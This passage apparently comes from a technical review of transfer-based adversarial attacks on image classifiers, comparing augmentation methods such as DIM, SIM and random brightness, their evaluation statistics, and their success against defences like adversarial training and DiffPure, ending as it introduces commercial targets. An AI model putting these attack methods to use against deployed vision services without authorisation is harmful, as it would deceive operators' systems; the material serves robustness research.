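| 8 | 0.4 | 0.027 | 44.4 | 37.8 |

The ordinary network has a noisy gradient, and resizing reduces the noise and improves transfer. For training budgets from 0.5 to 4, the gradient has little noise to begin with, so random resizing adds more noise than it removes and transfer falls. Resizing also has a drawback on every surrogate, because it moves the average gradient away from the original gradient by nearly the original's length.

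Even the lightest adversarial training more than doubled the transfer rate of plain MI-FGSM, a much larger gain than resizing gave the ordinary network. This fits the smoothing explanation well, but adversarial training also changes which features a network relies on, which could explain part of the gain.

The last row does not fit. With a budget of 8, the gradient is as noisy as an ordinary network's and resizing removes most of the noise, but the attack still loses 6.6 percentage points. Jiang and Chen also built a more exact formula for predicting when resizing helps, but it was right for only two of seven new surrogates. A simpler rule, based only on how consistent the gradient is under tiny changes, did better on ImageNet but was right for only three of seven surrogates on CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs. Jiang and Chen present the mechanism only as a candidate explanation.

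Another difficulty is that DIM uses one copy per step, not 20. With one copy, the variance ratios would be 20 times higher, about 1.1 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 8.7 for Inception-v3, so resizing does not reduce the noise within a single step on either network. If averaging explains DIM's success, most of the averaging must happen in the running total over successive steps. The same would be true of random brightness.

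### Flat maxima

Smoothing the gradient also changes where the attack ends up. For noise with a small standard deviation σ, the average loss over noisy copies is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[J(x+s)] \approx J(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial x_i^2}$$

Averaging the gradients of noisy copies gives the gradient of their average loss, so the attack tries to maximise that average. At a peak, the second derivatives are negative, and a sharper peak makes them more negative, which lowers the average. The attack therefore tends towards a broader peak, which researchers call a flat maximum, even if it is somewhat lower. If the target's loss resembles a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's, an image on a broad peak should still have a high loss on the target, while one on a narrow peak may not.

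This approximation holds only near the image. Halving the brightness lowers a pixel value from 200 to 100, so dimming tests whether the loss stays high far from the image in one direction, not whether it is flat nearby.

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) describes RAP, an attack that searches directly for flat maxima. At each step, it finds the nearby change that most weakens the attack, then updates the image so that the attack succeeds despite that change. In targeted attacks of 400 steps from a ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, RAP raised the success rate from 1.5% to 7.9% with DIM, from 1.8% to 9.3% with SIM and from 5.8% to 17.1% with Admix. Without augmentation or momentum, RAP left the rate at 0.1%. RAP improved the augmented attacks but could not replace augmentation in these tests, so augmentation probably does more than lead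 attacks to flat maxima.

Several papers from 2025 question whether flatness alone is enough for transfer. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) stresses that the loss must also be high, since a flat region of low loss is useless to an attacker. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) shows theoretically that flatness improves transfer only if the difference between surrogate and target is controlled. A flat region of high loss on one ResNet may not be flat or high on a vision transformer, so the paper seeks flatness across several surrogates.

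*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two measures of flatness. Zeroth-order flatness is the largest gap between the loss at the adversarial image and the loss anywhere in a small neighbourhood around it. First-order flatness is the steepest gradient in that neighbourhood, multiplied by the neighbourhood's radius. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that attacks using the first measure can get stuck if the neighbourhood is too small, while attacks using the second can settle on a flat patch next to a steep drop, which they call deceptive flatness.

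The steep drop probably lies outside the neighbourhood, or the search misses it. The loss cannot change by more than the steepest gradient times the distance, so a small first-order value guarantees a small gap in loss in a round neighbourhood. However, attacks estimate these quantities from a few samples. To address this, Zhang and colleagues combine both measures, and they report better transfer than six other attacks.

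Zhang and colleagues also mention that saturation may cause misleading flat areas. Saturation matters most in targeted attacks that use cross-entropy. Once the surrogate gives the target label a probability of 0.999, the slope of the loss with respect to that label's raw score is only 0.001. The surrogate's loss is then almost flat, even if the image fools no other network.

### Transfer as the attack continues

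If iterative attacks overfit, transfer should eventually fall as they take more steps. Dong and colleagues observed this drop for I-FGSM, though perturbation size and the sign function could also have caused it. With augmentation, untargeted attacks usually transfer better with more steps.

*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* reports that most attacks' success rates rose with the number of steps, then levelled off at around 20 to 30 steps. *SoK* (2023), a study of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, found a similar pattern and recommends running attacks until success stops rising. Some attacks got worse with more steps, and the paper notes that an attacker without access to the target cannot know when to stop.

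Defended targets may be one exception. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) tested momentum, DIM and the translation-invariant method together on Inception-v3. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised success on ordinary targets by 6.9% on average, but on ensemble-adversarially trained models success rose and then fell. Augmentation apparently delayed the decline on those models but did not prevent it.

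Targeted attacks often run for hundreds of steps because they have to build up enough evidence for a particular wrong label to beat 999 others. This is harder than an untargeted attack, which only has to weaken the evidence for the true label. At 2 brightness levels per step, a pixel can reach the budget of 16 in eight steps, so the attack uses most of its steps to rearrange the perturbation within that limit.

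More attack steps improve transfer little without augmentation. The table shows targeted success rates in percent from the RAP experiments, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target.

| Attack | 10 steps | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| DIM | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SIM | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Admix | 1.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
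| SIM with RAP | 0.2 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 9.3 |

These attacks used a loss based on raw scores, which does not flatten out as cross-entropy does, so saturation cannot fully explain I-FGSM's failure. SIM declines after 100 steps, as an overfitted attack would, but by less than one percentage point. It uses the same five brightness levels at every step, so running it longer adds no new kinds of copies. Adding RAP removes the decline.

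Stronger augmentation makes long attacks much more effective. After 900 steps on a ResNet-50 surrogate, the basic attack of Liu, Peng and colleagues, which combines momentum with a blurred gradient, had an average targeted success rate of 0.8% on 14 networks. Adding SIM raised it to 4.4% and DIM to 22.4%, while their own mixture of augmentations reached 83.0%. They found that attacks with strong augmentation improved considerably when run past the usual 300 steps. In their account, the basic attack quickly makes the surrogate almost certain of the target label, and augmentation prevents this, so later gradients can still improve the attack.

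Even strong attacks eventually stop improving with more steps. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks on six commercial models that process images and text. Average success was 69.5% after 100 steps, 85.5% after 300, 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. With 100 image pairs per model, the partial recovery at 500 steps looks more like a plateau than steady overfitting.

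### How well "overfitting" fits

The analogy between attacking a network and training one explains three results well, and engineers see the same patterns in training. Plain iterative attacks fit the surrogate closely and transfer poorly, attacking several networks at once improves transfer, and augmented attacks can run for longer before they stop improving.

But the analogy is too flexible to predict which augmentation will work. If resizing improves transfer, one can say it reduced overfitting. If it reduces transfer, as it does with adversarially trained surrogates, one can say it was too strong, just as excessive augmentation can harm training. Measuring the gradient gives a more specific prediction, though it is sometimes wrong.

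Yang and colleagues' finding that constant darkening also improves transfer is harder to reconcile with the analogy. Augmentation in training relies on variety, but a constant brightness factor gives the attack only one altered surrogate, f(rx), so it neither simulates a group of models nor averages over random copies. If constant darkening works as well as random dimming, the benefit comes mainly from replacing the surrogate with one better suited to transfer. SIM and the translation-invariant method's blur also use no randomness, so randomness is not essential to these gains.

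One possible reason is that darkening makes the gradient steadier by itself. Because dimming also shrinks the perturbation, the surrogate's input moves a shorter distance during the attack. In symbols, the gradient of J(rx) with respect to x is r∇J(rx), and its rate of change is r²H(rx), where H contains the loss's second derivatives. Relative to its own size, the gradient therefore changes at a rate proportional to

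$$\frac{r^2 H(rx)}{r\,\nabla J(rx)} = r\,\frac{H(rx)}{\nabla J(rx)}$$

where H and ∇J stand for their typical sizes. If these sizes were about the same for dark and bright images, halving the brightness would halve the relative rate of change. If the loss were perfectly unaffected by brightness, H would grow by 1/r² and ∇J by 1/r, which would cancel the benefit exactly.

This would explain why a constant factor can work and why a wider range, which included darker copies, worked better than a narrow one. Yang and colleagues reported success rates but no gradient measurements, so the explanation is still a conjecture. Measuring how quickly the surrogate's gradient changes direction at different fixed brightness levels would test it.

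## How gains in transfer are measured

Most papers on augmentation attacks repeat the same experiment. Researchers take 1,000 ImageNet pictures, compute adversarial images on one network with a budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6, and count how many of them other networks mislabel. The networks are usually a few Inceptions and ResNets, often with the three ensemble-adversarially trained models. Yang and colleagues tested random brightness this way. Wang and colleagues used the same number of images, budget and steps in their 2026 benchmark, but added vision transformers and other defences.

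Even under the same protocol, published success rates for plain MI-FGSM examples transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 range from 43.6% to 52.2%. This spread is wider than many of the gains the same papers report for new attacks, which makes results harder to compare across papers.

### Chance and the number of images

Suppose an attack would fool a target on 70% of all suitable pictures. The rate measured on a random sample of n pictures would still vary from sample to sample. The typical size of this variation, the standard error, depends on the true rate s:

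$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so roughly 95% of samples would give a rate between 67% and 73%. With 5,000 pictures, it would be 0.65 points.

If two attacks were tested on separate samples of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their success rates would be about 2 points. RT-MI-FGSM's 1.8-point lead over DIM on Inception-v4 is smaller than that, while a 7-point lead would be more than three standard errors. The 6.5-point lead on the defended models is also unlikely to be sampling noise, since it is about 3.6 standard errors even if all three models failed on exactly the same images.

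Researchers normally run both attacks on the same pictures, however, which allows a sharper test. Some pictures are easy for almost any attack and others are hard, and this shared difficulty cancels when the comparison goes picture by picture. Let b be the number of pictures on which only the first attack succeeds, and c the number on which only the second does. If the attacks are equally good, each of these b + c pictures is as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's test uses this fact:

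$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Chance alone would produce a z above about 2 or below about −2 less than 5% of the time. For random brightness and DIM on Inception-v4, b − c is 18, but b and c themselves are unknown because Yang and colleagues' tables contain only totals. If the attacks disagreed on 218 pictures, split 118 to 100, z would be 1.2 and the lead could be noise. If they disagreed on only 38, split 28 to 10, z would be 2.9. The lead passes the usual threshold only if they disagreed on at most 84 pictures. A lead of 70 pictures would pass it at any level of disagreement possible for two rates near 70%.

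Even a paired test at the 5% level will find a significant difference in about one of every twenty comparisons between equally good attacks. The single-surrogate results for random brightness include 24 pairings of surrogate and target, so a difference in the same direction across many pairings is better evidence than one narrow win.

Attacks that make random draws also give different results each time they run. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023; final version 2025) ran 23 attacks five times each on 1,000 pictures. Sixteen attacks make no random draws and gave identical results every time. The success rates of the other seven, which include all the augmentation attacks, had standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.3 points. Because the sixteen never varied, every run must have used the same pictures, so the standard deviations leave out the error from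 choosing the pictures. Zhao and colleagues found no statistical analysis in any of the 23 original papers.

The paired test already accounts for this variation if the program makes a separate random draw for each picture. If it uses one draw for a whole batch, an unlucky draw affects many pictures at once, and measuring the effect requires repeated runs.

### Which images count

A success rate also depends on what the target did with the original pictures. Wang and colleagues count errors on all adversarial images, including any made from pictures that the target already got wrong. Let e be the target's error rate on the originals and s the attack's success rate on the pictures that the target first labelled correctly. If the other pictures stay mislabelled, the measured rate S is

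$$S = e + (1-e)\,s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{S-e}{1-e}$$

The correction is small for most ordinary networks but can change the conclusion for defended ones. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 pictures that their ordinary convolutional networks labelled correctly, but one adversarially trained model got 22.2% of them wrong before any attack. PGD's success rate against that model was 22.1%, so the attack did not raise the error rate. DIM's published success rate was 22.9%, but by the formula it fooled the model on only about 0.9% of the pictures that the model had labelled correctly.

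Li and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing pictures that all the networks in their main test labelled correctly. They report each target's accuracy on the adversarial images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. They chose accuracy because it makes it easier to add new targets later, whereas a fair success rate would require pictures that the new network also labels correctly. However, requiring every network to be right leaves out pictures that are harder to classify, which are probably easier to attack.

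*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the fooling rate, which leaves out images that fail to fool the surrogate. This measure would make random brightness look better. RT-DIM fooled its Inception-v3 surrogate on 93.9% of images and Inception-v4 on 75.3%, while DIM fooled them on 99.2% and 69.6%. If every image that fooled Inception-v4 also fooled the surrogate, the fooling rates would be 80.2% for RT-DIM and 70.2% for DIM. RT-DIM's lead would grow from 5.7 to 10 percentage points, partly because it failed more often on the surrogate.

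### Budget, steps and networks

With a budget of 16, strong attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time on easy targets, which hides differences between them. Using a ResNet-50 surrogate, Zhao and colleagues found that DIM fooled the convolutional network DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of pictures and their version of SIM on 93.8%. When they halved the budget to 8, the rates fell to 91.6% and 74.4%, so DIM's lead grew from 5 points to 17. On a vision transformer, where neither attack was near 100%, halving the budget reduced DIM's lead from 7.4 points to 4.4.

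The limit of ten steps suits some attacks better than others. In the same study, attacks that rely only on momentum peaked within ten steps, and further steps sometimes reduced transfer. Augmentation attacks without momentum needed more steps, so Zhao and colleagues ran them for 50. They recommend publishing a plot of success against the number of steps, which would show whether an attack had stopped improving or begun to get worse.

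The choice of networks can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Yu and colleagues tested twelve attacks on 18 targets, including spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DIM had a higher fooling rate than MI-FGSM on VGG-16 (76.3% to 62.0%), but a lower one on a spiking version of a 34-layer ResNet (66.5% to 76.0%). In Wang and He's tests, variance tuning added 28 points to MI-FGSM's transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, but in Yu and colleagues' tests it reduced the rate on VGG-16 from 62.0% to 56.9%. The two experiments used different surrogates and may have differed in other settings.

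Two papers may also use different networks under the same name. Wang and colleagues point out that the torchvision library now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger augmentation, which are more robust than the old ones. They recommend the new weights and ask researchers to save adversarial images as ordinary files, such as PNG or JPG, before testing them. PNG only rounds pixel values to whole numbers, while JPG compression alters the picture further and may remove part of the perturbation.

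### TA-Bench

Li and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, TA-Bench, changed most of the usual protocol. It tests attacks on 25 networks, ten of which also serve as surrogates, using 5,000 images. The perturbation budget is 8, and each attack runs for 100 steps with a step size of 1. Augmentation attacks use one transformed copy of the image per step.

Every target in TA-Bench also prepares its input as it would in normal use. A ResNet-50, for example, resizes the picture to 256 pixels a side and then crops out the central 224-pixel square. Many earlier papers fed the adversarial image straight into the network. For I-FGSM images made on a ResNet-50, restoring this preparation raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, which removed about an eighth of the attack's successes.

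The ten surrogates differed greatly in how well their attacks transferred. With the strongest combination of augmentations and momentum, attacks from the transformer ViT-B reduced the other networks' average accuracy to 32.7%, and attacks from a ResNet-50 reduced it to 35.7%. Attacks from Inception-v3, the most familiar surrogate in this literature, were the weakest, reducing it only to 58.6%. An improvement measured on Inception-v3 may therefore come mostly from fixing the weaknesses of an unusually poor surrogate.

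That strongest combination consists of random noise, random deletion of patches of the perturbation, DIM's resizing, random shifts and a variant of Nesterov momentum. Adding SIM slightly weakened this attack, raising the targets' accuracy, averaged over all ten surrogates, from 42.42% to 43.12%. Adding Admix instead raised it to 44.11%. With only one copy per step, SIM cannot average over its five brightness levels and presumably uses a single level each time, much as random brightness does.

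Li and colleagues suggest that patch deletion together with scaling changes the image so much that it no longer resembles anything the network learned from. The result shows that a method that improves a simple attack may not improve a strong one. Dimming may still be useful by itself, and they used each method's default settings without tuning the combinations.

The same happened to the NAA attack, which disrupts the features inside the surrogate that matter most to its decision. Adding NAA to plain I-FGSM lowered average accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%, the best result of any method of its kind. Adding it to the strong combination raised accuracy slightly, from 42.42% to 42.60%. A paper could therefore report a gain of about 19 points for NAA or no gain at all, depending on which attack it was added to.

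### Matching the number of copies

Researchers who propose a new attack often add it to an older one and compare the combination with the older attack alone. This can show that the new attack improves the older one when added to it, but not that the new attack is the better of the two. Zhao and colleagues note that the paper on the translation-invariant method never compared it directly with DIM, although both methods change the input. When they made that comparison, DIM did better.

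They also found that newer attacks often used more copies per step than the older attacks they outperformed. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a ResNet-50 as the target, variance tuning with 20 noisy copies succeeded on 68.62% of pictures, and DIM with one copy succeeded on 65.38%. When DIM also used 20 copies, its success rate rose to 76.46%, about 8 points above variance tuning.

The next table gives their success rates, in percent, for attacks without momentum that use a ResNet-50 surrogate, 50 steps and five copies per step for each augmentation. The last two columns average these rates over the four targets at budgets of 16 and 8.

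| Change to each copy | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Average, budget 16 | Average, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PGD) | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 54.3 | 36.3 |
| Resizing and padding (DIM) | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 76.2 | 62.8 |
| Random shifts | 96.9 | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 | 72.6 | 57.8 |
| Random noise (variance tuning) | 95.4 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 35.9 | 72.7 | 52.1 |
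| Brightness scaling (SIM) | 93.8 | 85.6 | 61.8 | 29.5 | 67.7 | 48.8 |
| Faint second picture (Admix) | 86.7 | 83.5 | 53.4 | 26.5 | 62.5 | 48.4 |

DIM, the oldest of the five augmentations, came first on every target. SIM is especially relevant to random brightness because it seems to have been run as random dimming, with five copies per step. The listed settings give it a range of factors from 0.1 to 1, and its results varied between runs, which the original method's would not. This dimming added 13 points to PGD's average at the standard budget, and DIM's resizing added 22.

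Zhao and colleagues explain the ranking by how much each change alters the surrogate's raw score for its predicted label. DIM altered this score most, by 0.23, while random noise altered it by only 0.000091. But shifts altered it 19 times as much as noise did and transferred no better than noise on average at a budget of 16, so the explanation fits only part of the table.

The comparison is fair in the number of copies, but it tests simplified versions of the attacks that include only each one's main idea. Admix therefore appears to lack the dimmed copies in the published method, which may be why it did worse than SIM here but better in other tests. Random brightness normally uses momentum, and these results do not show how dimming and resizing compare when both use it.

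Li and colleagues applied the same reasoning to attacks that average gradients within a more elaborate method. Their control for variance tuning averages gradients over the same kind of noisy copies, with the same number of backward passes per step, but omits the correction carried over from the previous step. The control transferred better than variance tuning, and two other attacks also transferred less well than similar controls. Most of the benefit may therefore come from augmentation and averaging rather than from the ideas the papers offer to explain it.

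In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, some later attacks do worse than older ones. DIM averaged 49.6% with one copy per step, while three later augmentation attacks, ATTA, LPM and MaskBlock, averaged between 39.7% and 41.8%. AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign function with a smoother one, averaged 36.3%, below plain MI-FGSM at 38.3%. Wang and colleagues blame this on comparisons that omitted relevant baselines. Their benchmark does not equalise computation across attacks, but they recommend that future papers report how much each attack needs.

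Giving each attack the same number of copies is only one way to equalize computational effort. *SoK* argues for equal running time, because a real attacker wants the highest success rate in the time available and has no reason to stop at a fixed number of steps. A faster attack can then use the time it saves for more steps or copies. Running time depends on the hardware and how well the code is written, so a useful report would include both running time and the number of gradient evaluations.

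By these standards, the comparison between RT-MI-FGSM and DIM was reasonable because their settings matched. The comparison between RT-DIM and DIM also used equal computation, but it tested a combined method against one of its own components.

### Visibility under the same budget

Two attacks with the same budget can differ in how visible they are, because the budget does not limit how many pixels change by the full amount. Zhao and colleagues measured this in several ways, including the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

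$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMS}}$$

The peak signal-to-noise ratio compares the maximum pixel value, 255, with the root mean square (RMS) change per pixel value, so a higher ratio means a smaller perturbation. The ratio was 28.1 dB for PGD, 28.0 dB for DIM, 27.7 dB for brightness scaling and 24.9 dB for MI-FGSM, which correspond to RMS changes of roughly 10.0, 10.2, 10.5 and 14.6 brightness levels. A perturbation that changed every value by the full 16 levels would have a ratio of 24.0 dB.

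Momentum thus came with a perturbation about 45% larger under the same budget, although differences in the number of steps may have contributed. Resizing and dimming barely increased the perturbation's size. Another measure, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person, with higher scores meaning more different. The scores were 0.175 for PGD, 0.176 for DIM and 0.290 for MI-FGSM. Augmentation therefore improved transfer while making the perturbation barely more visible by either measure.

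On a third measure, FID, DIM scored almost twice as badly as PGD (66.1 to 33.8). FID compares the features that Inception-v3 computes from two sets of images. An attack that transfers well to Inception-v3 may disturb those features without looking any worse to a person, so FID may be a poor measure of visibility here.

Zhao and colleagues also showed 3,000 pairs of adversarial images to ten graduate students who knew the subject. The students gave the lowest ratings to attacks in which a trained network produces the perturbation in one pass. These attacks were also among the most transferable in the study, so part of their advantage came with more visible changes. All the pairs came from ten photographs, which limits how far the ratings generalise.

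### A fair test of random brightness

A test comparing random brightness with SIM and DIM would have to give all three the same momentum and the same amount of computation.

1. Choose 5,000 pictures that every network labels correctly, and use Inception-v3, ResNet-101 and a vision transformer as surrogates. The first two matter because dimming did relatively better on one and resizing on the other.
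2. Tune each attack's probability and range on separate pictures and on networks that play no part in the final test.
3. Give each attack 50 gradient evaluations, once as five copies over ten steps and once as one copy over 50 steps. Keep the step size at 1.6 and clip to the budget.
4. Store black as zero when dimming, and weight the copies' gradients in the same way for random brightness and SIM.
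5. Save the images as PNG files, let each target prepare its input as usual, and repeat the test at budgets of 8 and 16.
6. Run every random attack five times, and publish the result for each picture so that others can make paired comparisons.

The one-copy version of SIM would pick one of its five levels at random at each step, so it would differ from random brightness only in how often it uses dark copies. Two more attacks would separate the effect of darkness from that of randomness. One would fix the brightness factor at the average of the random range, and the other would draw it from a narrow band around that average. The same design could test RT-DIM against SIM and DIM combined, which is the more relevant comparison for an attacker who wants the highest transfer rate.

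With 5,000 pictures, such a test could detect quite small differences. If two attacks disagreed on a fifth of the pictures, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{5000}} \approx 0.0063$$

or about 0.6 points. A lead of 1.8 points, like the one that random brightness had over DIM on Inception-v4, would then be almost three standard errors.

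## Defended models and commercial systems

The "adversarially trained" models in the random brightness experiments all come from ensemble adversarial training, a defence that transfer attacks had largely overcome before Yang and colleagues published. Augmentation has been far less effective against networks trained on worst-case adversarial examples generated against themselves. An attack's success rate against one kind of defended model is therefore a poor guide to its success against another kind, or against a commercial service with unknown defences.

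### How the main defences work

Ensemble adversarial training takes its adversarial images from fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot distort. These images come from a few networks and a weak attack, so the trained network may still fail on other perturbations.

Mądry and colleagues instead train a network against itself, using a stronger search for adversarial images than a one-step attack:

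$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Worst-case adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum for each picture, which is the image within the budget that gives the current network the highest loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that image. With ten PGD steps, each update needs eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes a version that needs less computation because it replaces PGD with a single step from a random starting point.

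Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of a picture with Gaussian noise added and returns the most common label. It comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the winning label has a share p of the votes, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give a length of 0.64. But changing every value of a 224-pixel image by 16/255 gives a perturbation of length 24.3, about 38 times as long. Transfer attacks at the standard budget can therefore succeed without contradicting the guarantee.

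Denoising defences clean the picture before an ordinary classifier receives it. HGD, which won the defence contest at NIPS in 2017, is a network trained to remove perturbations so that the classifier's later layers respond as they would to the original picture. NRP is another trained cleaning network. DiffPure adds noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learned to turn noise into pictures step by step, to remove the noise.

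### Ensemble adversarial training by 2019

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on the 2017 contest, describes an entry that fooled the defended Inception-ResNet-v2 on 87.4% of images. The team did not hold that network out for testing, so the attack probably used its gradients. Two years later, attackers could fool defended networks without using those networks' gradients.

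Lin and colleagues computed attacks jointly on four ordinary networks and tested those attacks on the three ensemble-adversarially trained models. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (ens3) | Inception-v3 (ens4) | Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 66.4 | 60.9 | 41.6 | 56.3 |
| DIM with blurred gradient | 85.2 | 80.2 | 73.3 | 79.6 |
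| DIM with SIM and Nesterov momentum | 88.2 | 85.1 | 69.7 | 81.0 |
| All of these together | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.3 | 93.5 |

The full combination reached 93.5% without any defended surrogates, whereas RT-DIM's later 72.1% used two. The 93.5% depended heavily on using several surrogates, since the same combination averaged only 53.0% with Inception-v3 alone.

The attack from Lin and colleagues also fooled HGD on 96.1% of images and a smoothed classifier on 71.4%, compared with 36.9% and 27.1% for MI-FGSM. But they did not test an ImageNet model trained with worst-case adversarial training, which they describe as hard to scale to large datasets. Their results are strong evidence against several defences of the time, but not against adversarial training in general.

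The narrower meaning of "adversarially trained" was still in use in 2021, when *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* described using models from Tramèr and colleagues as common practice.

### Ordinary mistakes in the 2026 benchmark

The next table gives error rates in percent for attacks that Wang and colleagues computed on an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Attack | Worst-case adversarial training | HGD | Randomized smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
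|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| SIM | 40.8 | 35.6 | 28.3 | 60.3 | 17.7 |
| DIM | 41.4 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 58.3 | 19.9 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

Most of the 39.7% for I-FGSM against the adversarially trained model is probably ordinary error, so the model is probably less vulnerable to this attack than it appears. The benchmark's tables do not include the model's error on unattacked pictures, so it has to be estimated.

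This model's error rate on the original pictures is unlikely to be much higher than 38.4%, its lowest error rate under any untargeted attack (ADA), because attacks rarely correct a network's mistakes. It could be lower, but many unrelated attacks produced rates between 39% and 42%, as we would expect if they added few mistakes to those the model already made.

The same method works on the adversarially trained model that Zhao and colleagues tested. The lowest rate for any attack on it was 21.7%, half a point below the model's known ordinary error of 22.2%.

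Other adversarially trained networks make about as many mistakes. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), DenseNet, ResNet and EfficientNet models trained this way misclassified between 31.9% and 38.5% of unattacked ImageNet images.

If the benchmark model's ordinary error is 38.4%, I-FGSM fooled it on about 2% of the pictures it had labelled correctly, MI-FGSM and SIM on 4%, DIM on 5% and OPS on 37%. Resizing (DIM) and dimming (SIM) greatly increase transfer to ordinary networks but hardly increase it to this one. OPS does much better, though probably with far more computation. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) plots each target's error on unattacked pictures as a baseline, so readers don't need to make such estimates.

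Targeted attack results are easier to interpret, because a model's ordinary errors seldom match the attacker's chosen label. L2T, which learns its augmentations during the attack, produced the chosen label on 86.8% of images against HGD, but on only 0.2% against the adversarially trained model and 2.9% against DiffPure. Of the other targeted attacks, OPS reportedly reached 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, and none of the rest exceeded 0.3%.

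That exception looks like an error. OPS's targeted success rate against an ordinary VGG-16 was only 19.7%, and Wang and colleagues write that all the targeted attacks had limited effect on defences. The OPS figures for defended models may be untargeted error rates entered in the wrong table.

### Robust surrogates against robust targets

An attacker can do better against worst-case adversarial training by using a surrogate that is also adversarially trained. Zhao and colleagues tested one such attack, which raised their defended model's error from 22.2% to 62.0%, fooling it on about 51% of the pictures the model had originally labelled correctly. DIM with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled it on about 0.9%.

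The surrogate had trained with twice the target's perturbation budget, which may have helped. But it did worse against an ordinary DenseNet-121, succeeding on 77.7% of images, compared with 99.0% for DIM. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended therefore has to guess or combine surrogates.

*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) takes the second approach. Its surrogates were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks, and its attack, CWA, did much better than older methods against eight other adversarially trained models. The 2026 benchmark used four ordinary surrogates, and there CWA reached 43.9% on the adversarially trained target, compared with 43.4% for simple averaging of the surrogates. This suggests that CWA's advantage on defended models depends on robust surrogates.

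Fine-tuning one surrogate can also work. DRA fine-tunes a network so that its gradients better follow the distribution of images in each class. With a ResNet-50, DRA reached 70.8% on the benchmark's adversarially trained model, about ten points more than OPS. Against this defence, the choice of surrogate seems to matter more than the choice of augmentation.

### Does DiffPure give a false sense of security?

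Zhao and colleagues argue that white-box tests overstated DiffPure's robustness. DiffPure's developers reported that it resists white-box attacks better than adversarial training does, yet some transfer attacks defeat it without using any information about the defence. A white-box attacker could use the same images, so a white-box test that finds the model robust at the same perturbation budget must have missed them.

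DiffPure's error rate depends heavily on the attack. It was 8.3% on unattacked pictures and rose to 14.6% with brightness scaling, 16.1% with DIM and 21.4% with MI-FGSM. It reached 62.0% with CDA, which trains a network to generate perturbations, and 69.4% with the adversarially trained surrogate. Augmentation alone exposed little weakness in this test, but OPS exposed much more in the 2026 benchmark, with an error rate of 88.9%.

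Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of noise DiffPure uses. Gaussian noise consists largely of fine detail, so removing it also removes finely detailed perturbations, while broad patterns survive. NRP has the opposite weakness because it learned from broader perturbations. Its error was 78.9% with PGD but 3.9% with CDA. With GAP, another generated attack, its error was 2.0%, lower than its 9.8% error on unattacked pictures, so the cleaning network apparently damages pictures that have no perturbation to remove.

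These results show that DiffPure is not robust to every perturbation of 16 brightness levels. They do not refute robustness claims at smaller budgets, and a fair comparison with the original white-box results would have to use the same budget. Still, an evaluation using only DIM or SIM would have greatly overstated DiffPure's robustness.

### Commercial image services

Google Cloud Vision, which labels uploaded images, is the usual commercial target. Google can change the model at any time, so each result applies only to the version tested.

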